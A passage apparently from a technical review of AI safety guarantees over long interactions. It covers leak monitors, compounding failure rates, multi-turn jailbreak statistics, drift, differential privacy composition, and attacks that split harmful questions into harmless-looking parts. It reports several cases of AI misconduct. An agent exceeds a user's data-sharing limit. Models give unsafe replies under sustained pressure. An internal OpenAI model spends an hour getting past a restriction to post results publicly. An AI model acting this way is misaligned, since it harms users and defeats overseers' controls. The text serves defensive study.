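where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if leaking and clean runs look alike and 1 if they never do. In one test every leak was of an obviously wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A twenty-line program caught them all, while nine language models averaged only 60.9%. One added sentence, which told the monitors to check the type, raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. So some of the failures of single-run monitors are avoidable, and only the rest need a second run.

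When a single run's transcript contained no sign of the leak, accuracy stayed at chance from 2 turns to 64. When given a second run and the rule, five of seven models held steady or improved as interactions got longer, but the other two lost up to 39 points.

### Agents tested for violations

A guard's inability to detect a violation matters only if agents commit it. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 by keeping the free slots fixed and changing only the hidden reason. In 80 episodes, its offers showed no dependence on the reason, which puts the rate of violations below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The model also refused an injected instruction to forward data in all ten trials, and stayed within a narrow permission to share in another ten. With so few trials, each of those two results is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The audit covers only one model on the cases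 tested, and a developer would have to repeat it for the next model.

An open-weights model, Qwen3-30B, did worse on a different kind of violation. Its user had consented to sharing a limited total amount of calendar information, and in 22 of 60 attempts the agent exceeded the limit through steps that were each permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 attempts. A guard that kept a running total and denied any action that would exceed the limit stopped all the violations and blocked none of 120 harmless attempts. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

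This violation has a bad prefix, which ends with the disclosure that takes the total over the limit, so a guard needs only the relevant history, not a comparison of runs. The 22 failures are therefore evidence about premise 1, but they don't show how often agents leak information through the pattern of their choices.

### What a comparison costs

None of the six guard designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares two runs with the same purpose. They judged the designs from published descriptions, without running the software. Some guards do run an agent twice, but to address a different problem. *MELON* (2025) repeats a task with a neutral request in place of the user's, and flags a possible injected instruction if the agent still makes a similar tool call.

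A second run takes more computing power, and it must have no real effects, or the client would receive two invitations. To test for a leak, the guard needs a plausible substitute for the secret, such as a calendar in which the interview is an ordinary meeting. The guard must also ignore harmless differences, since a model rarely words a reply the same way twice.

Xu measured what happens when a monitor ignores too much or too little. Monitors that compared only the piece of data the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that data and flagged 0.9% of clean replies, but they caught only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of those other leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

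A method that works for one such policy may also fail for another. Detecting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, likewise requires comparing replies to users with different opinions. Given two runs and a rule, Xu's monitors detected it with an average accuracy of 83.9%, but accuracy for individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

### Who decides what the agent may reveal

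Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing D and α can take substantial human judgement. The scheduling case is unusually simple because the user's permission practically defines D. Even there, their first analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a leak that did not exist. The software had counted a difference in phrasing, although the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions.

Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted text, which avoids the need for a separate policy for each task. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends this comparison from leaks to actions. Under attack, an agent may do only what the reference agent could do with the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text. If the task is to pay an invoice, an agent that obeys an injected instruction to make a second payment violates this requirement, because the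 reference agent pays only once. Obeying an instruction to change the payee is allowed, because the reference agent would pay whomever the invoice names. The user could still lose the money, so choosing the reference agent also requires judgement.

Passing separate tests for leaks and actions does not guarantee safety either. Dongol describes a reported attack on Secret Network, a system that runs confidential transfers inside protected hardware. The operator of a machine simulates a transfer without ever completing it and learns whether the sender's balance covers the secret amount. In the reference system, a completed transfer reveals the same fact, so the attack passes the test for leaks. An uncompleted transfer in the reference system has no effects, and neither does the simulation, so the attack also passes the test for actions. But no run of the reference system reveals the fact without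 completing the transfer. The attack therefore fails Dongol's stricter requirement, relative robustness, under which the same reference runs must reproduce both the leak and the effects.

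## How failure rates add up and change as an interaction lengthens

Even a guard that has everything it needs, including a second run to compare, will make mistakes. Xu's monitors were right 90% of the time when they had two runs and a rule for comparing them, but premise 3 of the proposition requires a check that is correct on every history that can arise. No trained model is that reliable. A realistic safety claim therefore has to allow for some probability of failure on each turn and account for what happens to that probability over many turns.

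### From one turn to a thousand

Say that a failure occurs at turn t if the agent proposes an action that could complete a bad prefix and the check permits it. If the other four premises hold, a trajectory can violate Φ only if it contains at least one failure. Suppose that failures at different turns are independent and that each has probability ε. The chance of getting through T turns without a failure is then (1 − ε)ᵀ, so

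P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If each turn independently has a failure probability of ε = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over ten turns, 10% over 100 turns and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 turns, the failure rate per turn must be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Real failures are rarely independent, but another bound does without that assumption. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. If the probability of a failure at turn t is at most εₜ, then

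P(at least one failure) ≤ Σ εₜ, summed over all T turns.

At a failure rate of 0.001% per turn, the sum over 1,000 turns is 1%, almost the same as the exact probability of at least one failure if failures are independent. At 0.1% per turn, the sum is 100%, so it provides no useful limit on the risk.

A developer doesn't know in advance who will use the model or what they will write, so each εₜ has to hold for every history that can arise at turn t. An average over test conversations is not enough, because a user can steer towards the histories where the model is most likely to fail. If a rate ε holds for every history, the first formula is an upper bound even without independence. Whatever has happened so far, the chance of getting through the next turn is at least 1 − ε, so the chance of getting through all of them is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The main difficulty in practice is finding an ε that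 holds for every history.

The failure rates in the sum can also differ from turn to turn. In a task of 1,000 steps, perhaps 980 only read public web pages and cannot violate Φ. The other 20 can then each have a failure rate of 0.05%, fifty times the uniform rate, and the total stays within 1%.

### How long agent tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

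A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. Suppose an agent makes one tool call for every two minutes of human work. A 27-hour task then takes 810 calls, and with a failure rate per call of ε = 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 56%. If the number of calls doubles whenever the horizon does, the failure rate per call has to fall about tenfold each year to keep the risk per task constant.

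That projection depends on the doubling time, which is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

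### Failures that come in clusters

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long debugging job is different because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Steps that depend on each other in this way are unlikely to fail independently.

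If failures cluster, the formula can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the agent fails at a rate of 10% per turn on 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest. The average is still 0.1% per turn. Over 1,000 turns, almost all of the tasks in that 1% contain a failure, so the overall share is about 1%, whereas the formula gives 63%. The formula also overstates the risk, though by less, whenever each task has its own constant failure rate. For a given average, the more those rates differ, the smaller the share of tasks with at least one failure.

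In METR's tests, successes and failures clustered strongly by task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would succeed on only about one task in 64, and all six would fail on about one in 64. These are failures of ability, and safety failures may cluster differently.

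Clustering is also much less reassuring when someone is looking for failures. A user who works out which tasks are prone to failure can choose one and have a close to 100% chance of causing a failure.

### When one mistake leads to more

The formula can also understate the risk, because a failure can change the history in a way that makes further failures likely. Researchers have studied this effect in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from a teacher's demonstrations. For example, a program might learn to steer a car in a racing game from recordings of a skilled player. If it steers badly once, it may end up at the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow because the player never went there.

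Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Let ε be the average rate at which the learner departs from the teacher's choice in the situations the teacher meets. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + εT².

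Until its first mistake, the learner meets exactly the situations the teacher would have met, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ, the learner's error rate in the teacher's situations at that step. Nothing is known about the learner's behaviour afterwards, so the bound uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the extra cost is at most T times the sum of the εₜ. That sum is εT, so the extra cost is at most εT².

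The quadratic growth can actually occur. Suppose a program repeats a bit by copying its previous output, with a 0.1% chance of flipping it each time. After one error, every output is wrong until another error reverses it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives an average of 4.7 wrong outputs in 100 steps. If someone corrected the previous output before every step, the average would be 0.1.

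The bound is on the number of wrong steps. The chance of making at least one is still at most εT, because until its first mistake the learner faces the same kinds of situations as the teacher. So if a single leak does all the harm, the T² growth is irrelevant, but it matters whether ε was measured in the right situations.

The refusal rate on a set of stored prompts doesn't establish even the linear bound. In imitation learning, the learner faces the same environment as its teacher, so the teacher's recordings show what the learner will meet until it errs. The equivalent for refusal would be recordings of a perfect refuser talking to the people who will use the model, including those who want to misuse it. Developers instead train and test mostly on stored prompts, but users adapt to the model they are actually talking to.

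Other assumptions only partly fit. Preference training and reinforcement learning don't penalise every departure from a teacher, and many different replies to a request may be equally safe, so a departure isn't necessarily a failure. Adding up costs of at most 1 per step suits a count of unsafe replies better than a leak, where the first failure may be the only one that matters. The central mechanism still applies, because a model's earlier replies are part of its input. After one concession, it is working from a history that a perfect refuser would never have produced.

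Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for an ε measured in the situations the learner reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. The extra cost is then at most uεT. In a chat, u may be close to 1 if cost means the number of unsafe replies, since a teacher that refuses perfectly could decline the next message. For an agent that has published a password, u could be as large as T if every later step exposes more data, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. To measure this ε, the teacher has to judge the model's own trajectories.

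Later work shows how much the growth depends on the problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, a learner that can consult the teacher does no better than one that only has recordings. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' result, since u can be as large as T if nobody can recover from a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with length when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so that result doesn't apply to it directly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that experiments in which consulting the teacher helped have typically not isolated the effect of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises,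 so some of the gains that researchers credited to stopping errors from compounding may have another source.

### Accumulation, drift and pressure

Long interactions can go wrong more often than short ones for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. With accumulation, the failure rate per turn stays constant but there are more turns, so the developer has to reduce the rate or the number of risky steps. With drift, the history itself raises the rate, although nobody intends it to, and a shorter history or a reminder of the rules may help. With pressure, someone chooses each message to cause a failure, and the provider may do better to notice the persistence and end the conversation.

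A test that reports only whether a conversation contained an unsafe reply cannot separate these causes. Recording how often replies are unsafe at each position is more informative. If failures are independent and the risk to a conversation grows only because it contains more replies, the fiftieth reply is as likely to be unsafe as the first.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, made such a recording for three open-weights models. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch. For long ones, they sampled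 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

| Model | Request | Safe first replies | Safe 6th replies | Safe 51st replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

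Independent failures at a constant rate would give the same percentage in all three columns. A constant rate could still produce a decline if a model that failed once kept failing in every later reply, because failed conversations would then accumulate. This explanation roughly fits GPT-OSS-20B's early replies to the medical request. A 10% chance of a first failure at each reply would leave 53% of conversations safe at the sixth reply, not far from the observed 46%. But by the 51st reply it would leave only 0.5% safe, and the observed figure was 28%. Some conversations must have recovered, or been much less prone to failure from the start.

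The explanation fails completely in the four rows that begin at 100%. Even if the true figure were 99.5%, which rounds to 100%, and no conversation recovered, 97% of sixth replies would be safe, but the observed figures are between 43% and 61%. The failure rate must have risen after the first reply, by an amount that could not have been calculated from the first replies.

Drift is harder to distinguish from pressure here because every conversation had a persistent user. Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. After about the fifteenth to twentieth exchange, it rated roughly half or more of those messages as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. The wording of the latest message therefore can't explain the decline by itself. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which remain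 in the transcript, make further concessions more likely, much as in the imitation-learning bound. They also warn that a mild message may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. An experimenter could separate the two causes cleanly by placing the same harmful request after harmless conversations of different lengths, which would vary the history while keeping the pressure constant.

The study used fairly small models, only two requests and one automated judge. Its results agree with those of *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that accept images as well as text and found that harmful responses became more frequent as dialogues grew from two turns to eight. For some models, though, most of the harm already appeared in two-turn dialogues, which are too short for much to accumulate.

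*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a training method for models of the same kind, attributes the drop in multi-turn tests to the combined effect of longer dialogues and stronger attacks, since an adaptive attacker's later messages are also its best ones. Its evaluation includes a survival rate, a measure borrowed from medical statistics. The rate is calculated by finding, for each turn up to the eighth, the share of previously safe dialogues that stay safe, then multiplying these shares together. This is the same calculation as (1 − ε)ᵀ, but with a measured rate for each turn instead of a single assumed rate, so it remains correct when the rate changes between turns.

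### Models that do better over several turns

More turns do not always mean more failures. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but their study covers many more commercial models than academic studies do. The table shows the attack success rates for some of these models, all of which have since been superseded.

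| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

All three Amazon Nova models in the study had lower multi-turn rates than single-turn rates. Nova Lite's multi-turn rate was 34.74 points lower than its single-turn rate, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, 7.89%. If the single-turn rate ε applied to every turn of a T-turn conversation, the multi-turn rate could not be lower than the single-turn rate, because 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ is never smaller than ε.

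The most likely reason is that the two tests used different attacks. A single-turn attack has to fit in one prompt, so that prompt may contain a stronger attempt at manipulation than any one message in a longer conversation. A model may also become more cautious once the direction of a conversation is clear. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative rather than causal, and its results can't distinguish between these explanations. But the two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so a ranking of models by single-turn results may be wrong for conversations.

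Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast has a reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before it replies. Turning this mode on lowered the multi-turn rate by 44.83 points in an otherwise identical test. The attacks were equally persistent in both modes, so the difference must come from how the model handled the conversation rather than from the number of turns or the pressure.

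### Long interactions without an attacker

Reports from ordinary use offer better evidence of drift, since most users aren't trying to make the model fail, though a distressed person may still press for an answer. After cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates, so the statement shows that the company had seen the problem but not how common it was.

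In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. That figure is for sensitive conversations in general. In May 2026, OpenAI announced improvements in long conversations, along with tests in which the warning signs came in one conversation and the request in another. Safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting level, so these percentages don't show how many failures remain.

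OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides evidence on agents. OpenAI had built an internal model to work by itself for very long periods, and paused its use after failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model's behaviour stayed within bounds for longer. Nobody was attacking these models, so user pressure can't explain the forgetting. The training's success suggests that forgetting helped cause the unwanted behaviour, although OpenAI published no figures and changed the model in other ways at the same time.

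The same model also accumulated risk in a way that shorter-running models had not. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, while the instructions of a public benchmark asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restriction and then posted publicly. The more often an agent tries, the more times a guard has to succeed. If a guard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an agent has a 1% chance of getting through in one attempt and a 63% chance in 100. A guard's failure rate per attempt therefore has to be judged against the number of attempts the agent will make, and that number can change with the next model.

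### Changes inside the model

Some researchers study how a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, change over a conversation. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports that in structured multi-turn tests, these representations moved steadily away from those associated with refusal, with abrupt jumps when the context assigned the model a role. Models that seemed robust on isolated requests could fail rapidly. But these conversations were designed to probe for failure, so they do not show the effect of length alone.

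Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, compared harmful trajectories with harmless ones in six open-weights models. Let hᵢ be the model's representation just before it receives the i-th piece of context, such as a user's message or a tool result, together with whatever the model wrote just before it. Let u now stand for a direction in the space of representations, chosen because harmful steps tend to move the model along it. The score of one piece of context is the distance it moves the model in that direction, (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u. When these scores are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total after piece t is

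(hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u,

where h₀ is the representation before the interaction begins. The total measures how far the whole interaction has moved the model, and many small steps can produce as large a total as one big one.

Harmless interactions also moved the models in this direction. In a test where about a quarter of the pieces of context showed any sign of an attack, the harmless movement hid most of the harmful movement. The total, with a threshold set on harmless examples, detected only 7 to 40% of attacks, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues then adjusted the direction to ignore movement common in harmless interactions. Removing the average harmless movement, which tracked how far along the interaction was, was not enough, so they also removed variation that depended on whether the text came from a user or a tool and on which tool it was. After these adjustments, the total detected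 60 to 85% of attacks. In a different test, where every turn advanced the attack, the total detected every attack even without the adjustments.

A change in a model's representations over a long conversation does not by itself show that the model has become less safe. Studies of drift need to compare these conversations with harmless ones of similar length. A direction in the representations that predicts failure may not cause it.

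Reminders test the cause more directly, because a reminder should help if the model retains its rules but has stopped applying them. *SafeMT* found that models may overlook safety policies during a dialogue and that reminders reinforce them effectively. Wang and colleagues added a reminder whenever the total passed the threshold, and the success rate of attacks fell from 84% to 25% in the test where every turn advanced the attack and from 97% to 52% in the other. However, besides restating a rule, their reminder identified the suspicious step and, if the conversation was harmful, included an instruction to refuse the whole task. An agent might follow that instruction whether or not it had drifted, so the drop is good evidence that the intervention works but weaker evidence about why the agent had been failing.

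## Privacy guarantees that survive repetition at a known cost

Developers can only estimate how often a model fails per turn, and the rate can change as the interaction gets longer. Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics from confidential records, avoids both problems. It adds random noise to every answer, and the amount of noise limits what the answer can reveal about any one person, whatever questions came before. Its theorems also give a limit on what any number of answers can reveal together. Apple and other large technology companies have adopted the method, according to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024).

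### A limit on what one answer can reveal

Statistics about large groups can expose a single person. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe a medical database that answers two questions: how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and how many patients not named X have it. Each answer covers thousands of people and seems harmless alone, but if the counts are 412 and 411, together they show that X has the trait.

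Let M be a procedure that answers a question about a database with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set T of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T].

The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, lies between e^−ε and e^ε. With ε = 0.1, no answer is more than about 10.5% likelier under one version of Mr X's record than under another. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies an observer's odds by its likelihood ratio. If an observer knows every other record and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Mr X has the trait, the answer will move that estimate to somewhere between 47.5% and 52.5%.

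One person changes a count by at most 1. Adding noise z with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|z|) is enough, because moving z by 1 changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the noise is between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. The hospital can still report that roughly 400 patients have the trait, but the noise hides the difference of 1 between the two counts.

Differential privacy compares the probability of each result under two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) explains why the definition limits the ratio of these probabilities, not their difference. A procedure that picks one of n patients at random and publishes that patient's entire record always exposes somebody, even though changing one record changes the probability of any result by at most 1/n. The procedure fails the ratio test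 because a record published with probability 1/n under D may be impossible under D′.

Like the confidentiality policies that require comparing two runs, this definition concerns what would have happened with different data, so nobody can check it by inspecting an answer. The designer uses the formula for the noise to prove that a system satisfies the definition, but no such formula exists for a language model's replies.

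### Adding up the cost

Suppose an analyst receives k answers, each from an ε-differentially private procedure with fresh noise. The probability of the full sequence of answers is a product of k factors, one for each answer given the answers before it. Replacing D with D′ multiplies each factor by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(kε). The k answers together are therefore kε-differentially private, a result called basic composition. This holds even if the analyst chooses each question after reading the earlier answers, because the limit on each factor holds for any question.

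The designer can thus set a total ε and use it up gradually, which *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares to spending money. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10.

Under the definition as it stands, no general rule can give a smaller total than basic composition. Suppose a person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely otherwise. One "yes" is three times as likely if the truth is yes, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If an interviewer asks ten times and the person randomises afresh each time, ten "yes" answers are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely if the truth is yes, which is exactly the limit set by basic composition. However, a person whose true answer is yes says "yes" all ten times in only about 6% of interviews. Usually some answers are false and cancel out true ones.

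Advanced composition takes advantage of this cancellation. It uses a relaxed definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Vadhan interprets δ as a limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing all the data, so it has to be tiny. The theorem, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Vadhan proved and *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) restates, implies that k answers, each ε-differentially private, are together (ε*, δ′)-differentially private for any δ′ > 0, where

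ε* = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term covers unlucky deviations from the average and grows only with the square root of k, while the second covers the average drift towards the truth. For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the terms are 4.80 and 1.05, which total about 5.85 instead of 10. A tighter version in the lecture notes *Advanced Composition of Approximate DP* gives 5.30. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the best possible bound and constructed procedures that reach it, so a tighter bound has to use more information about the procedures than their ε and δ.

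At these settings, the basic rule gives the smaller total for up to 28 answers and the advanced rule for 29 or more. Both totals for 100 answers give weak protection, since even 5.85 would let an observer go from 50% to 99.7% sure. To keep the total at 1, each answer may add 0.01 under the basic rule or about 0.02 under the advanced one. With either rule, the noise has to grow with the number of answers. Dwork and Roth write that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever method is used to protect the data. Differential privacy cannot remove that limit, but it lets the designer calculate how close the limit is.

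### Two anonymous tables that identify a patient

An older approach, k-anonymity, makes identifying details such as age and postcode less precise, so that each person's details match those of at least k − 1 others in the table, and publishes the rest of each record exactly. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows how this can fail when two organisations publish tables that cover some of the same people.

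In their example, an employer knows Alice's postcode and knows that she is 28 and recently visited two hospitals. In one hospital's table, she must be among four patients under 30, of whom one has AIDS, one has heart disease and two have a viral infection. In the other's, she must be among six patients under 35, of whom one has AIDS, one has flu, two have tuberculosis and two have cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis, even though the first table satisfies k-anonymity with k = 4 and the second with k = 6.

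Ganta and colleagues tested this on two census databases, with occupation as the secret and 5,000 people who appeared in both releases. With k = 5, combining the releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of these people in one database and about 60% in the other. Larger groups lowered the rate. Two stricter variants of k-anonymity also leaked. Ganta and colleagues assumed that the attacker can find each person's group. For one anonymisation method, a simple rule found the group for about 70% of people. They acknowledge that nobody had designed these schemes for several independent releases.

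The weakness of k-anonymity is that it describes a single published table and implies nothing about a reader who has another. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure, and it holds whatever the reader already knows. Ganta and colleagues show that, whatever someone believed beforehand, the probabilities they assign after seeing the output differ by at most e^ε − 1 (about 0.105 when ε = 0.1) from those they would have assigned if the procedure had run without Alice's data. The other hospital's table is part of what the reader knows, just as earlier conversations are part of what the verifier knows in auxiliary-input zero knowledge. But the guarantee limits only what the new release adds. If the other hospital publishes Alice's diagnosis outright, adding noise to this hospital's statistics cannot protect her.

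### Budgets and sessions that change along the way

Analysts often decide how accurate an answer they need only after seeing earlier ones. A promising result may justify a larger ε for the next question. The total privacy loss then depends on the answers, which the usual composition theorems do not allow. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced the privacy filter, a program that tracks the ε values and halts before the total exceeds a preset cap. Under the basic composition rule, adding up the ε values is still valid, because the likelihood ratio of any particular transcript is at most e raised to the sum of its ε values, and the filter keeps every such sum within the cap.

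Advanced composition needs more care, because its probabilistic argument assumes that nobody adjusts the privacy parameters in response to earlier results. According to *DDUO* (2021), the early filters for advanced composition had slightly worse constants than the ordinary theorem. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) constructed filters that essentially match the theorem.

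An analyst may also hold several sessions at once and use an answer from one to choose a question in another, as in the parallel attack on zero-knowledge proofs. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, prove that interleaving causes no extra privacy loss if each session is ε-differentially private. For basic composition, this follows from two facts. The sessions use separate noise, so the probability of the combined record is still a product with one factor for each session, and each session's limit covers every sequence of questions, including questions based on another session's answers. Vadhan and Wang left open whether the relaxed definition composes equally well. A later theorem, used in *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023), shows that it does. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive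 Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) covers interleaved sessions whose ε values the analyst chooses along the way.

All these theorems require that the sessions share no hidden state. Suppose the hospital adds the same noise to both sickle cell counts. Each count is still private on its own, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and reveals Mr X's status exactly. Joint state is as damaging here as it is in universal composability, which excludes it or treats it separately.

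### When a refusal reveals the secret

A database could give exact answers instead of adding noise, and refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's data. This resembles a model that considers the whole conversation before deciding whether to refuse. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addressed a flaw in this approach. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, illustrate the flaw with three numbers.

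Suppose the numbers are the bonuses of three employees, in thousands. A user asks for their sum, gets 15, and then asks for the largest bonus. If it is 7, the answer is harmless, because the user cannot tell who received it. If it is 5, all three bonuses must be 5, so the answer would reveal them all. The database therefore refuses only when the largest bonus is 5, and a user who is refused knows that everyone got 5.

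A simulatable auditor avoids this by deciding only from the questions and the answers it has already given. Since the sum is 15, the largest bonus could be 5, so the auditor refuses whatever the bonuses are. The user could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. However, the auditor also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless. A privacy filter's refusals are likewise safe because they depend only on ε values that the analyst already knows.

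A language model's refusal is informative in this way when it depends on something the user does not know. For example, a company assistant that has read the board's papers might be asked whether the company will accept a takeover offer. If it replies "no" when that is true and refuses to comment otherwise, a refusal means yes. Premise 5 of the proposition then fails because the refusal completes the leak. To prevent this, the assistant would have to decline every question about takeovers, including the ones it could answer harmlessly.

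A chat model's decision to refuse usually depends only on the request and the conversation, so the user learns only about the developer's policy. But if a model corrected wrong guesses about a dangerous procedure and declined to comment on right ones, its refusals would confirm the right guesses. A model that becomes more cautious because of a note from an earlier conversation could also reveal the note's existence to someone else who uses the account.

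### A measure of movement towards dangerous knowledge

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, apply the idea of a limit on each answer to dangerous knowledge. They measure how far a model's answers move someone towards the correct answer to a harmful question, even if no single reply is objectionable. Let p₀ be the probability that the person assigns to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

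p₁ · log(p₁/p₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 0.9 · ln 9, or about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

A defence meets the paper's (k, ε) limit if the expected leakage is at most ε for any k questions and any starting beliefs on an agreed list. (This ε is not the ε of differential privacy.) Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, k answers to questions asked in separate conversations leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given the harmful fact.

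The dependence term can account for the whole leak. Suppose an agent sends a secret bit in two shares, and learning either value of the bit counts as harmful knowledge. Each share alone leaks nothing, so ε is 0, but together they leak ln 2, or about 0.69, all of it in the dependence term. A developer who knows only that each answer is within its limit cannot work out the total leak. Differential privacy has no such term because the designer adds fresh noise to each answer, so the answers depend on each other only through the data and the choice of questions.

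Glukhov and colleagues selected 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters would block. They had small models ask larger, filtered models only about harmless-looking parts of these questions, then measured how much the small models learned. On average, this leaked more information than a standard method of getting around a model's refusals. It worked about as well against a model that had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

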